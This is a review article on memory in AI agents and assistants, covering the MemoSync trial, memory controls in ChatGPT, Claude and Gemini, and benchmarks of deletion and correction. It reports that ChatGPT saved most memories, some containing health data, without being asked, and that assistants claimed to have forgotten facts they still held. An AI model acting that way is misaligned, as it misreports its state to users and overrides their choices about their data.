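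This kind of inference can be wrong even when treatment is randomly assigned. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, gives the example of a teacher who assigns weekly quizzes to randomly chosen students, whose grades then improve. A researcher wants to know whether the quizzes worked by making students study longer. But students who love mathematics both study longer and do other things that raise their grades. The analysis therefore counts those other benefits as effects of study time, which makes b too high and c′ too low. In Simonsohn's simulation, a factor that carried none of the effect appeared to carry all of it. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) likewise warns that even experiments cannot remove some threats to conclusions about mediators.

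The researchers in the MemoSync trial assigned each participant to a system but couldn't control the participant's monitoring accuracy. A careful participant might both check the memory more often and ask for clearer records, so monitoring would correlate with alignment even if neither caused the other.

The questionnaire also links the monitoring and alignment scores. To measure monitoring, it had participants rate how completely and accurately the agent remembered each listed record. Every listed record was in the store, so the correct rating was always 5. A participant who gave high ratings to everything would therefore score well on both measures without knowing much about the memory. The scope questions overlap too. If a participant believed that the agent had given a record the scope she wanted, her two scope scores for that record had to be the same, whether she was right or wrong.

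The analysis also explains alignment but not task scores. Automatic memory had better alignment than the shared file but produced worse websites. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its short summaries were easy for people to follow but left out details the agent could have reused. Knowing what an agent remembers helps people correct it but doesn't guarantee better work.

The claim about monitoring is still plausible. The same problem came up in the interviews, and the smaller application gap shows that MemoSync users had a more accurate idea of what the agent had applied. But participants had little reason to maintain the memory, since they had about two hours to build websites they would never use again, and this could also explain the lack of edits to the shared file.

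### What could explain the higher scores?

The trial is good evidence that MemoSync as a whole improved scores on these tasks, but it does not show which part was responsible. MemoSync changed how records entered the store, which ones the agent read, when people could interrupt and what they learned afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. A fairer test of monitoring would give everyone the same store and selection method, and show the citations and audits to only half of them.

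MemoSync was already significantly ahead of both alternatives in the first session, when there was no earlier session to remember. The researchers think MemoSync captured and selected useful information from the first turn onwards. The review steps might also have led people to state their requirements more fully, or the audits might have prompted them to correct the code. Either effect would help with a single job and have little to do with long-term memory.

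The last session provides some evidence that MemoSync's benefit grows over time. Relative to the average for each task, MemoSync participants gained 3.8 points between the third and fourth sessions, while the automatic group lost 9.3 and the shared-file group lost 5.9. The difference between MemoSync and the shared file was not significant (p = 0.075). The groups' changes also did not differ significantly from the first session to the second or from the second to the third.

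The scoring system measured whether the websites worked more than it measured memory. Of the 30 checks, only the two on colour schemes resemble a preference a user might store. The others tested functions such as search, booking and payment. No check tested whether the agent kept following a rule like M-07 in later sessions.

The task scores also depend on how reliable the judge is. Lu and colleagues had four volunteers check 200 of the benchmark's automatic results in each category, and they accepted 90.5 per cent for what a visitor sees, 94.0 per cent for the server and 97.5 per cent for the database. But two Qwen models produced those results, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. They found 97.5 per cent agreement between its ratings of control accuracy and human labels on 200 records, but they report no such check for the task scores. Since the same judge scored all three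 groups, its errors seem unlikely to account for the whole lead.

The two projects were also unusually alike. Both were rental sites built with the same tools, so a record carried from one to the other was unlikely to do much harm. At the start of the second project, MemoSync's average alignment on scope was 68.0 per cent, slightly below automatic memory's 69.7 per cent. Clear scopes should matter more when projects differ in ways that these two did not. For example, if an agent applied the rule about cents to a shop that charges in Japanese yen, which has no cents in everyday use, it might multiply every price by 100.

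### A week with nine developers

Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They agreed to spend at least two hours with it, received free access to the models and gave an interview at the end.

Three of the developers usually inspected the selected records and the log of past turns before deciding whether to change anything. Five others tended to go straight to editing records or choosing which ones the agent should use, and one did both. A developer in the second group said that the agent's output often went wrong only in particular places, so he preferred to mark the relevant record as mandatory for the next turn instead of rewriting and resending the whole prompt. Another had let a memory file grow beyond 2,000 lines and had checked it only after something went wrong. He found it easier to maintain the store when MemoSync proposed changes as he worked.

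Two developers used the transfer feature heavily. They carried common requirements from one project to another and passed information between conversations running at the same time.

Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches in the second half of their logged activity, and its work made up a larger share of that activity. One said he "gradually felt confident enough to delegate complex tasks to it". Another gave the agent a task and left to write a paper. When he returned, the audit had flagged a record that the agent had not followed, which he said he would have missed the way he worked before. A third saw the agent cite the wrong record and stopped it at once.

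Greater delegation isn't necessarily an improvement. The trial had no comparison group, and people may delegate more to any tool as they get used to it. The researchers also didn't measure whether the delegated work was correct. A developer who has learned to rely on the audit may overlook errors that it misses. Some participants in the Semantic Commit study similarly skipped entries that the software had not marked.

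The developers also wanted fewer confirmations. Two did not want to approve the selection of records when they gave simple instructions. One thought the system should save his stated preference for a style of variable names without asking. Another wanted the audit to repair the errors it found without waiting for permission.

These requests qualify the trial's finding on workload. Developers may tolerate repeated approvals for two hours in a paid study but tire of them in daily work, where people can start approving proposals without reading them. But approvals are also one way developers learn what the agent has stored. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to save explicit, narrow preferences automatically, showing each with an undo button, and to ask first when a change would affect other projects or contradict an existing record.

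The system would then have to judge which changes matter. Zhang and colleagues say that current models tend to give all instructions the same priority, and they leave this problem to future work. They also warn that a developer can approve only what the agent shows. If MemoSync leaves the rule about cents out of its proposed selection, Ben may confirm the list without noticing, and the log will record his approval. They recommend that such systems also show which records the agent did not select and why, and log the agent's decisions separately from the developer's.

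## Memory controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

In MemoSync, developers approve each record before it enters the store. ChatGPT and Claude save information while people use them, and users can correct or delete it afterwards. The companies decide which parts of the memory users can open, and they changed that selection in 2026.

### What each assistant shows

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of *saved memories*, short notes that the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that reads past chats and writes memories from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) announced a memory system built on this process. The system updates memories as time passes, so after a trip, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that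 she went there in July 2026.

Users of the new system see a summary instead of the list. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is a high-level view that may leave out details. ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It lists sources below some answers, such as an old chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that other factors may also have shaped the answer. Some users can switch back to the older list, where each memory is a separate item.

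Claude used to condense a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, and a few organisations still have that version. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a version that stores memories as separate topics and saves them during the chat. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that users can see everything Claude remembers and edit or delete any of it. The same memory serves ordinary chats and Claude Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving immediately takes away the pause at the end of a chat, when users might have decided not to keep it.

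| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| See | A summary of the main points, and sources below some answers | A list of topics, each with its full text |
| Add | Ask ChatGPT to remember something, or type it into the summary | Ask Claude to remember something |
| Change | Correct the summary or a saved memory | Edit a topic, or tell Claude what to change |
| Delete | Delete one item, or clear the summary and turn memory off | Delete one topic, or reset the whole memory |
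| Keep one chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or a chat with memory turned off |

The options in the last row work only if the user picks them at the start of a chat. A user who realises halfway through that she has shared too much has to remove the information afterwards.

Google introduced a Memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls Gemini already had. Users could turn memory off, start a temporary chat, or use the settings, chat history and activity pages to inspect and remove what Gemini had retained. Gemini can also draw on a user's emails, files, calendar, photos, contacts and location if she connects those services, which makes deletion harder. Google tells users they may have to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either can keep supplying the information.

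### Deleting a memory and deleting a chat

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to help her apply for jobs elsewhere, and it stores a memory that she is looking for a new job. She later decides to stay and wants the assistant to forget her job search. The information is in both the stored memory and the original chat.

OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories made from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them separately.

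If she deletes only the memory, the chat remains. In ChatGPT, the past conversation still contains her messages about the job search. In Claude, users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old chats, and a search could find the March conversation even after she has deleted the topic from Claude's memory.

ChatGPT also has a weaker option, "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information but does not delete it from its source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information fully to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

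The software can derive the same memory again from the original chat, just as an agent can rewrite a deleted rule from the episodes behind it. OpenAI acknowledges one such case, in which ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats after a user turns memory off and later back on. Correcting the summary changes only the derived text, so the original chat still contains the old version. The HEAMS tests examine whether such corrections and deletions take effect in practice.

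When an organisation turns off Claude's memory for its workplace accounts, Claude stops using the stored topics, but Anthropic does not delete them. Employees can't view or delete their topics until the organisation turns memory back on, and Claude can then use those topics again. Anthropic keeps no audit log of individual employees' edits, so an organisation can't use one to find out who changed a record before a mistake.

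### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

Two groups of researchers examined memories that ChatGPT had saved for real users. The participants exported their own data and donated it. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They wanted to know how often a user had asked for a memory, and found out in three steps:

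1. They searched each export for entries from the tool that ChatGPT used to save memories.
2. They traced each entry back to the message the user had sent just before it.
3. They searched that message for words and phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "forget".

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same approach on a larger collection. Their list of commands covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and they also accepted near matches to catch typing errors. They measured closeness with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. In its usual form, the score is

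similarity = 1 − (changes / length of the longer text)

"Remeber" is missing one of the eight letters in "remember", so its similarity is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 per cent. Zaman and Hoque set the threshold at 80 per cent after checking 200 messages by hand. Lower thresholds counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands, and higher ones missed obvious typing errors.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
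|---|---|---|
| Participants' countries | Mostly the US and Europe | India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
| Recruitment platform | Prolific | Clickworker |
| Users with saved memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Memory updates | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Updates after a detected command | 84 (4.1%) | About 327 (4.64%) |

The datasets were collected separately, and only three of the 80 participants in the first study lived outside the US and Europe, so any overlap must be tiny. The close agreement between such different groups of users is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote most saved memories without a direct command.

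Both studies could still miss some requests to remember something, such as "From now on, call me Sam", which contains none of the listed words. Dash and colleagues report only English keywords, although 30 of their 65 users with memories wrote mainly in other languages. But the second study's multilingual list produced almost the same share, which suggests that language was not the main reason for the low figure.

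Users also may not object to a memory they never asked ChatGPT to save. A vegetarian who has left memory on may be pleased that ChatGPT noted her diet. Both papers describe their result as a loss of user agency, but they measured the wording of messages and did not ask users which memories they wanted.

Most of the memories had some basis in what users had written. Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84 per cent of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. They report this as 84 per cent of memories being directly grounded in the user's text, which is an overstatement, since common words will match in any long history. In a more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and classified 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weak case, a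 user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the "unsupported" memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not access.

ChatGPT also saved sensitive details. About 7 per cent of the memories in the first study contained data that the GDPR gives special protection, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save such details unless the user asked. Zaman and Hoque classified 41 per cent of memories as health disclosures, but this figure is doubtful because most of these were details such as age, gender or occupation. The same classifier also gave more than half of them the lowest risk score, which was meant only for texts with no personal health data.

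Both studies cover only the older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's current export no longer includes memory entries. If so, outsiders can't repeat the count for the new system, and users can't check the summary against a full record. Anthropic includes Claude's memory in its exports.

### The case for automatic memory

OpenAI argues that a list of notes users have asked ChatGPT to save serves them badly. It compares the old system to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date, since a user who asked for a restaurant in Singapore rarely told ChatGPT when she had gone home. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new system is better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. In one of its examples, a diver asks what she needs to buy for her "underwater photography setup".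 ChatGPT gives general advice about compatible parts without memory, but with memory it uses saved details of her camera, housing and lights to recommend a particular product.

The donated data support part of this argument. If ChatGPT had saved only what users asked for in recognisable words, about 95 per cent of those memories would not exist, and users would have had to repeat any details they still needed. People also seldom maintain a memory store themselves, as the shared-file group in the MemoSync trial showed.

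An assistant that saves notes automatically can still show each one as it saves it, with a button to undo it. Claude does something close to this for sensitive topics. It leaves them out by default, and if a user allows them, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Anthropic also blocks Claude from saving some information, including government identity numbers and immigration status, even when the user asks it to.

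### What users believe and want

Users need to understand what a chatbot's memory is for its memory controls to help them. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation. Others thought ChatGPT remembered their chats by adding them to the model's training data. A third group came closer to the real system, describing software that picks out and stores important points. Many admitted that they didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

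These beliefs affect what people disclose. A user who thinks ChatGPT stores nothing after the window closes may talk freely about her health, while one who thinks it will be trained on her words may avoid a useful feature. Several interviewees left personal details out of what they typed. One doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database.

The interviewees wanted to choose what went into the memory, correct it, and see which memories an answer had used. One suggested a warning icon that would appear when new information contradicted an old memory and let him decide whether to accept the update, much as Semantic Commit does. Another had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. The researchers caution that extra controls can add mental effort and "privacy fatigue", in which people tire of making decisions about their data.

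*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 ChatGPT users described ChatGPT's memory as unforgetful, detailed, accurate and without emotion. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. The researchers call this a negative expectancy violation, meaning that the reality was worse than expected. Yet participants also thought that memory could help build a relationship with the assistant, and they wanted it to be easier to see and control rather than simply reduced.

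### Setting rules before the assistant saves anything

Xu and colleagues studied what people tell an assistant and later wish it would forget. They recruited people who had experienced this, and 146 of them described 179 incidents. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories, including familiar ones such as health, finances and identifying details. Others rarely appear in lists of protected data, including negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and conflicts with friends or colleagues.

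Whether people wanted something forgotten depended as much on context as on subject. A person might be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed. The survey excluded people who had no such regrets, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Claude's published list of sensitive topics, which includes health, religion and politics, leaves out some things that respondents wanted forgotten.

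The researchers then built FENCE, which lets a user choose categories in advance. When a message falls into one of them, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The assistant can still use the information during the current conversation. A banner shows which category triggered the rule, and the user can override the rule.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary assistant whose memory they could inspect and clean up afterwards. Each person did the same task with both, in varying order, using a fictional situation based on an incident from their own past. After asking for help, they had to imagine they didn't want the assistant to keep what they had told it.

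With the ordinary assistant, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memory. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant got the assistant to agree to forget a phone number, then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't know, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant replied, "I don't believe it."

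| Median rating | Ordinary assistant | FENCE | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.028 |
| Trust in how it manages memory | 3 | 4 | 0.036 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 0.288 |

Ten people trusted FENCE more, two trusted it less and three gave equal ratings. The drop in mental effort could be due to chance. Participants said FENCE saved them from repeated cleanup, but they had to set the rules and decide when to override them.

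The task favoured FENCE because participants were told to want what it had already done. FENCE also opened with an explanation of how its memory worked, which could account for some of the gain in understanding. No part of the comparison later required the missing memories, so it could reveal little about the drawbacks of protecting too many conversations. Participants raised that problem themselves. One didn't want to lose a character's traumatic history from a story in progress, and pointed out that a single sensitive message could exclude months of unrelated work in a long chat.

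### Better-founded trust, or only more of it?

Higher trust in a system is an improvement only if people trust it because its memory works as displayed, and would trust it less if it didn't. Xu and colleagues measured how much people trusted each system after one task, but they did not introduce faults into FENCE to test whether anyone would notice.

FENCE would sometimes fail in ordinary use. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the model it uses found 81.7 per cent of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and 68.2 per cent of the labels it gave were right. The share of unprotected conversations could be smaller than the share of missed labels, since one correct label triggers protection. But a user who sees the banner appear correctly once or twice may stop checking. One participant said that after FENCE had protected information as expected, there was "no point in me following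 up further".

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 pilot study, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when the memory was hidden and raised their opinion when it was visible. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to display memory, even if the display is incomplete.

The MemoSync trial, which compared people's beliefs with what the agent had done, is still the best evidence that visibility can make those beliefs more accurate. No study of the consumer assistants made that comparison.

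How much a user can infer from a display depends on whether it is complete. ChatGPT's summary leaves things out, so if the employee finds nothing there about her job search, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. If Anthropic's description is correct, the job search's absence from Claude's list should mean that it isn't among Claude's stored topics, though Claude may still be able to find it by searching old chats. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison said he preferred Claude's design at the time, which showed each search of past chats, because knowing what went into the context helped him anticipate its effect on the model.

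Users also need evidence that does not come from the model. An assistant may say it has forgotten something because that is a likely reply to the request, even if the stored memory has not changed. Xu and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software keep a record of each protected disclosure, showing the text that triggered a rule, the category and what happened to the memory. The employee could then check whether the assistant had kept her job search out of memory without asking it. The record would have to be separate from the memory and inaccessible to the model, or it would become another copy of the information she wanted to remove.

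## Do corrections and deletions take effect? The HEAMS tests

Besides the task streams described earlier, Goel and colleagues tested whether users can find out what a memory system holds, correct or delete it, and limit what the system saves. These tests are part of HEAMS (Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems), which Mozilla funded and the Mila AI institute in Quebec developed.

### One agent with different memories

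The researchers ran the same agent on GPT-5.6 Luna throughout and changed only its memory system. An adapter connected each memory system to the agent and translated common operations such as "recall" and "delete" into that system's own commands.

| Memory system | What it stores | How it could delete in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Every entry word for word, with the most recent ones placed in the context | It couldn't |
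| Mem0 | Short facts that a language model extracts | It couldn't, because the adapter left out Mem0's command for deleting a record by its identifier |
| Letta | A core memory, plus a searchable archive | Its internal agent could edit the core memory but not delete from the archive or conversation history |
| HippoRAG 2 | Whole passages, linked by a graph of people and things | Only by the exact text of a passage |
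| MilaMem | Each message as written, plus a log of everything received | A language model chose up to five matching records and hid them from search |

MilaMem is the researchers' own prototype. They also ran the agent without any memory as a control.

### Asking the agent what it remembers

In 320 tests, a user asked the agent what its memory held on a topic. Sometimes the user asked where a fact came from or which of two conflicting entries was current. A language model scored each answer on several criteria, such as completeness, and gave half marks for partial success.

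Average scores ranged from 65.90 per cent for Letta to 84.00 per cent for the in-context system. These scores overstate how well the systems performed, because the agent with no memory scored 35.21 per cent, mainly by correctly saying that it had no information and not mentioning unrelated matters. Only 34.69 to 58.44 per cent of answers met every criterion.

The agents rarely invented memories. When the store held nothing on the topic, each system correctly said so in 39 of 40 tests. The agents left out stored information much more often. When a user asked for the stored information on a topic, no system gave a complete answer in more than 40 per cent of tests. The test doesn't show whether the agent failed to retrieve the missing information or retrieved it and left it out of its answer. Goel and colleagues recommend interfaces that let people view the store directly.

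### The same question before and after a request

To test corrections and deletions, the researchers used 100 conversation histories from *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which some facts depend on others. Each test had four steps:

1. The software loads the earlier conversations into memory.
2. It asks the agent about a fact that the user will later want deleted, and about one or two facts that depend on something the user will change.
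3. It replays the user's messages, which include the change and the request to delete.
4. It repeats the questions.

The software clears the current conversation before each message, so the agent has to answer from memory. The agent must not reveal a deleted fact, and it must give only the new answer after a fact is changed.

For each question, let b be 1 if the agent answered correctly before the requests and 0 if it didn't. Let a be 1 if its later answer was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't. With N questions, the success rate is

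success = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N) / N

An agent therefore gets credit only if it had the fact beforehand. Under this condition, the agent with no memory scored zero on deletion. It would otherwise have scored 94 per cent, because it can't reveal a fact it never had.

| Memory system | Knew the fact before the deletion request (%) | Erased it (%) | Knew the dependent fact before the change (%) | Updated it (%) |
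|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 98.00 | 0.00 | 94.51 | 0.61 |
| Mem0 | 98.00 | 0.00 | 90.85 | 2.44 |
| Letta | 83.00 | 19.00 | 73.17 | 3.66 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 99.00 | 0.00 | 88.41 | 3.66 |
| MilaMem | 98.00 | 47.00 | 81.71 | 3.05 |

The best system, MilaMem, erased fewer than half of the facts, and only in the sense that the agent stopped revealing them. MilaMem keeps the hidden text in its log. Its confirmation message lists the records it has hidden, but doesn't rule out that other records contain the same information.

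Goel and colleagues report that no system succeeded on more than 3.66 per cent of edit requests (6 of 164). All 164 questions were about facts that depended on the change, so this figure does not measure whether the systems could recall the changed fact itself. Letta, HippoRAG 2, MilaMem and the in-context system did much better with plain updates, correctly answering between 64 and 82 per cent of questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, another benchmark in the suite.

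### How one correction fails

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Maya's assistant has three records:

1. Maya works at the north office.
2. Maya drives to work. If she moves to the city office, she will take the train.
3. Maya leaves home at 8.00. If she takes the train, she will leave at 7.15.

In April she tells the assistant that she has moved to the city office, and it saves this as record 4. It should now work out that she takes the train and leaves at 7.15, though she has said neither directly.

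*The search misses the change.* When Maya asks what time she should leave home, record 3 closely matches her question, but record 4 barely does. If the search adds only record 3 to the context, the agent answers 8.00.

When she asks where she works, a plain similarity search finds both record 1 and record 4. It can't detect that one replaces the other, so the agent may give the old office or mention both. HEAMS counts either answer as a failure.

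*The dependent facts stay the same.* Even if the assistant correctly replaces record 1, record 2 still has Maya driving, and record 3 still has her leaving at 8.00.

*Copies survive.* Maya also asks the assistant to forget her home address, and it deletes the message in which she gave it. But a log still holds the original message, and the assistant had already written in a summary that she lives at 12 Mill Road and drives to the north office. HEAMS created similar copies because its software saved each exchange, including the agent's answer to the question asked before the deletion request. Ordinary assistants may also save a copy whenever they repeat a fact to the user.

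Jung and colleagues saw the first two kinds of failure when they tested six memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model. On average, the systems correctly updated only 3 per cent of dependent facts. In one case the researchers traced, a change made James Lee the correct answer instead of Hyunwoo Nam, but all six systems still answered Hyunwoo Nam. In four of them, the change never reached the model that wrote the answer. In the other two, the model received the change but still gave the old name.

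The most effective remedy in the HEAMS tests was to work out the consequences of a change when it arrives. Claude Opus 4.7, with a single text file as its memory, noted which fact each entry depended on and rewrote the dependent entries when that fact changed. On 20 test histories, success with dependent facts rose from 0 to 32 per cent, but accuracy at repeating stored facts exactly fell from 95 to 60 per cent. This setup cost about 23 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini with the same kind of file. Using Opus 4.7 didn't help Mem0, which cuts conversations into short facts and loses the "if" clauses.

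A person editing the store can do this work by hand. After correcting record 1, Maya could change record 2 to "takes the train" and record 3 to "7.15". A conflict check like Semantic Commit's might find both records for her.

### Requests in conversation and direct edits

The main limitation of HEAMS is that it tested only requests made in conversation, through adapters that hide some of the systems' own functions. Mem0's score of zero on deletion is weak evidence of what happens when someone finds a record in Mem0 and deletes it by its identifier. The common set of operations also leaves out direct editing of Letta's core memory, and HEAMS didn't test the memory pages in ChatGPT or Claude. A direct edit avoids one source of error, because no model has to work out which record the user means, but it doesn't update dependent facts or find other copies.

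The exact scores are also uncertain. Each system again had only one run, and the researchers didn't compare their judge's decisions with human ones. They chose MilaMem's settings using some of the same families of benchmarks, which may have raised its scores.

HEAMS also didn't check whether a deletion removed unrelated facts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* with a stricter benchmark called BEMULA. It contains 135 requests to forget something, spread over 50 synthetic dialogues. Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests, to show whether the system had stored the information at all. To pass, a system must forget what the user named and keep other facts. In most cases it must also learn a similar fact later and withstand five kinds of trick question, such as role play or asking the agent to confirm a guess.

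No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and most passed none. Many had no way to delete memories and stored the request as another message. Others deleted too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the LangMem system deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. An agent can also appear to forget by refusing to answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole conversation in its context, yet it often answered that it had no information about facts it should have kept.

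BEMULA's results for replaced facts also help to explain the low edit scores in HEAMS, because they show that these systems store corrections fairly easily but have difficulty removing the old versions. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and the trick questions often led the systems to give it.

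### Preventing storage in the first place

Users can avoid having to delete some entries by setting a *retention policy*, a rule on what the system may store. Goel and colleagues placed a filter in front of MilaMem. A language model compared each new entry with the user's policy and discarded entries that broke it. One policy was "Do not retain the user's health information."

The HEAMS tests used 96 one-sentence facts, eight in each of 12 categories. They applied 12 policies, each banning a different category, so every fact was prohibited under one policy and permitted under the other 11.

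| | Prohibited facts recalled (%) | Permitted facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MilaMem without the filter | At most 100 | 100 |
| MilaMem with the filter | At most 15.63 | 84.47 |

The figures for prohibited facts are upper limits because the results don't separate facts that the system only stored from those it could also recall. Every policy had at least one error in the test. The filter blocked at least five in six prohibited facts, but about two-thirds of everything it blocked was permitted. The wrongly blocked facts were mostly about sensitive subjects. The filter wrongly discarded government identity details in 62 of 88 cases and health facts in 44 of 88, but it never wrongly discarded a fact about pets, travel or work. The model seems to have applied its own standard of privacy as well as the user's rule.

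A user who bans health information may accept these losses, and similar filters also more than doubled MilaMem's resistance to planted memories. But the user won't know what is missing unless the system lists what it discarded.

### Stored but never used

A correct record also has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. On LongMemEval, where a history runs to about 490 messages, the search missed 54 per cent of the memories needed for the answers. On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, it missed 67 per cent. A user could have seen all of these memories in the store, but the agent answered without them.

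Behnam and Wang express a memory's effect on an answer as a product:

effect = probability of retrieval × effect when retrieved

Suppose a note about Maya's train raises the chance of a right answer by 60 percentage points when it is in the context, but the search finds it for only one relevant question in ten. Its average benefit is then 6 points, or zero if the search never finds it. In their experiments, 52.2 per cent of changes to the store had no effect on the retrieved context.

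Retrieving a few more records would often not help. In Mem0, the median rank of the missed evidence was 139 out of 291 memories.

HEAMS seems to give a more favourable result, since Mem0 and MilaMem retrieved relevant evidence for at least 99 per cent of LongMemEval questions. But this kind of measure usually counts a question as a success if the search finds at least one relevant record, whereas Behnam and Wang count every memory an answer needs, which is often several.

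Unused memories also complicate automatic deletion. A memory that the agent never retrieves looks as useless as one that doesn't help, and in these experiments, deleting the memories with the lowest estimated value did no better than chance. The researchers' remedy is to reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories, so that each gets a trial. With two such places in each of 90 tasks, each of 32 memories gets five or six trials. This raised the chance that the estimates would rank a randomly chosen needed memory above an unneeded one from 54 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

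A person who edits an agent's memory needs to see both the corrected text in the store and which records entered the context, as MemoSync shows. Alternatively, she can keep important rules in a memory file that loads in full.

### Checking and undoing changes with MemTxn

In a database, a *transaction* is a group of changes that the software makes together or not at all. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's memory, adding a check before each change and a way to restore the earlier state.

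When a model proposes a new memory, it must cite the passage the memory came from. MemTxn accepts the memory only if the passage appears in the source and contains every significant word of the new value in the same order. If a customer-service agent reads "We accept returns within 30 days", MemTxn would accept "within 30 days" and reject "not within 30 days".

In the test, MemTxn's rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 corrupted ones, while the best alternative accepted 49 of the corrupted ones. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers made the corrupted values by adding negations, swapping in outside words or changing the word order, which are the changes the rule detects. The rule would reject "within a month", a reasonable paraphrase. It would also accept "free after 30 days" from "Returns are not free after 30 days", because leaving out a word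 doesn't change the order of the others. Cui and colleagues say that the check doesn't establish whether a statement is true.

**Choosing a version.** If two stored facts conflict, MemTxn shows the agent only the later one. In the test questions, the latest statement is correct by definition. Across five models, MemTxn scored 17.06 to 24.07 points higher than an ordinary similarity search on F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. With GPT-5.4, the score rose from 58.98 to 83.95 on questions about a single fact, but only from 5.52 to 14.66 on questions that connect several facts. MemTxn could therefore help Maya's assistant identify her current office, but would help it much less in working out when she should leave home.

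**Restoring an earlier state.** Before each change, MemTxn saves a list of which version of every fact is active, and after a fault it restores the whole list. This matters when one correction changes several records. If Maya's assistant updates all three of her records by mistake, undoing only the first would leave her listed at the north office but taking the train. In the hardest test, where a fault affected 16 of 64 facts, MemTxn restored the full earlier state in all 272 runs. A method that undid a single entry failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left a change half finished or a log inconsistent.

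Someone or something else has to notice the fault and start the recovery. The tests also didn't cover repeated faults, simultaneous changes or damage to the saved list.

Recovery conflicts with erasure because MemTxn has to keep old versions to restore them. If Maya replaced her address with "address removed", the old address would still be in the version history. A system that offers both recovery and erasure needs a separate way to permanently delete old versions.

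### Deleting what the agent derived

Agents write much of their memory themselves, which creates more copies of the same information. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model derived 967 memories from 2,795 messages. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of a database and in backups. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0's software copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Forget the Lineage* proposes cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted copies unreadable by destroying the key.

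Finding every derived memory requires *provenance*, a record of where each one came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing the matching content and every message derived from it. To identify derived messages, it tracks which earlier text was in the context when the model wrote each message. This could delete too much. If Maya's address was in the context when the assistant planned her holiday, the plan might count as derived even if it never mentions the address.

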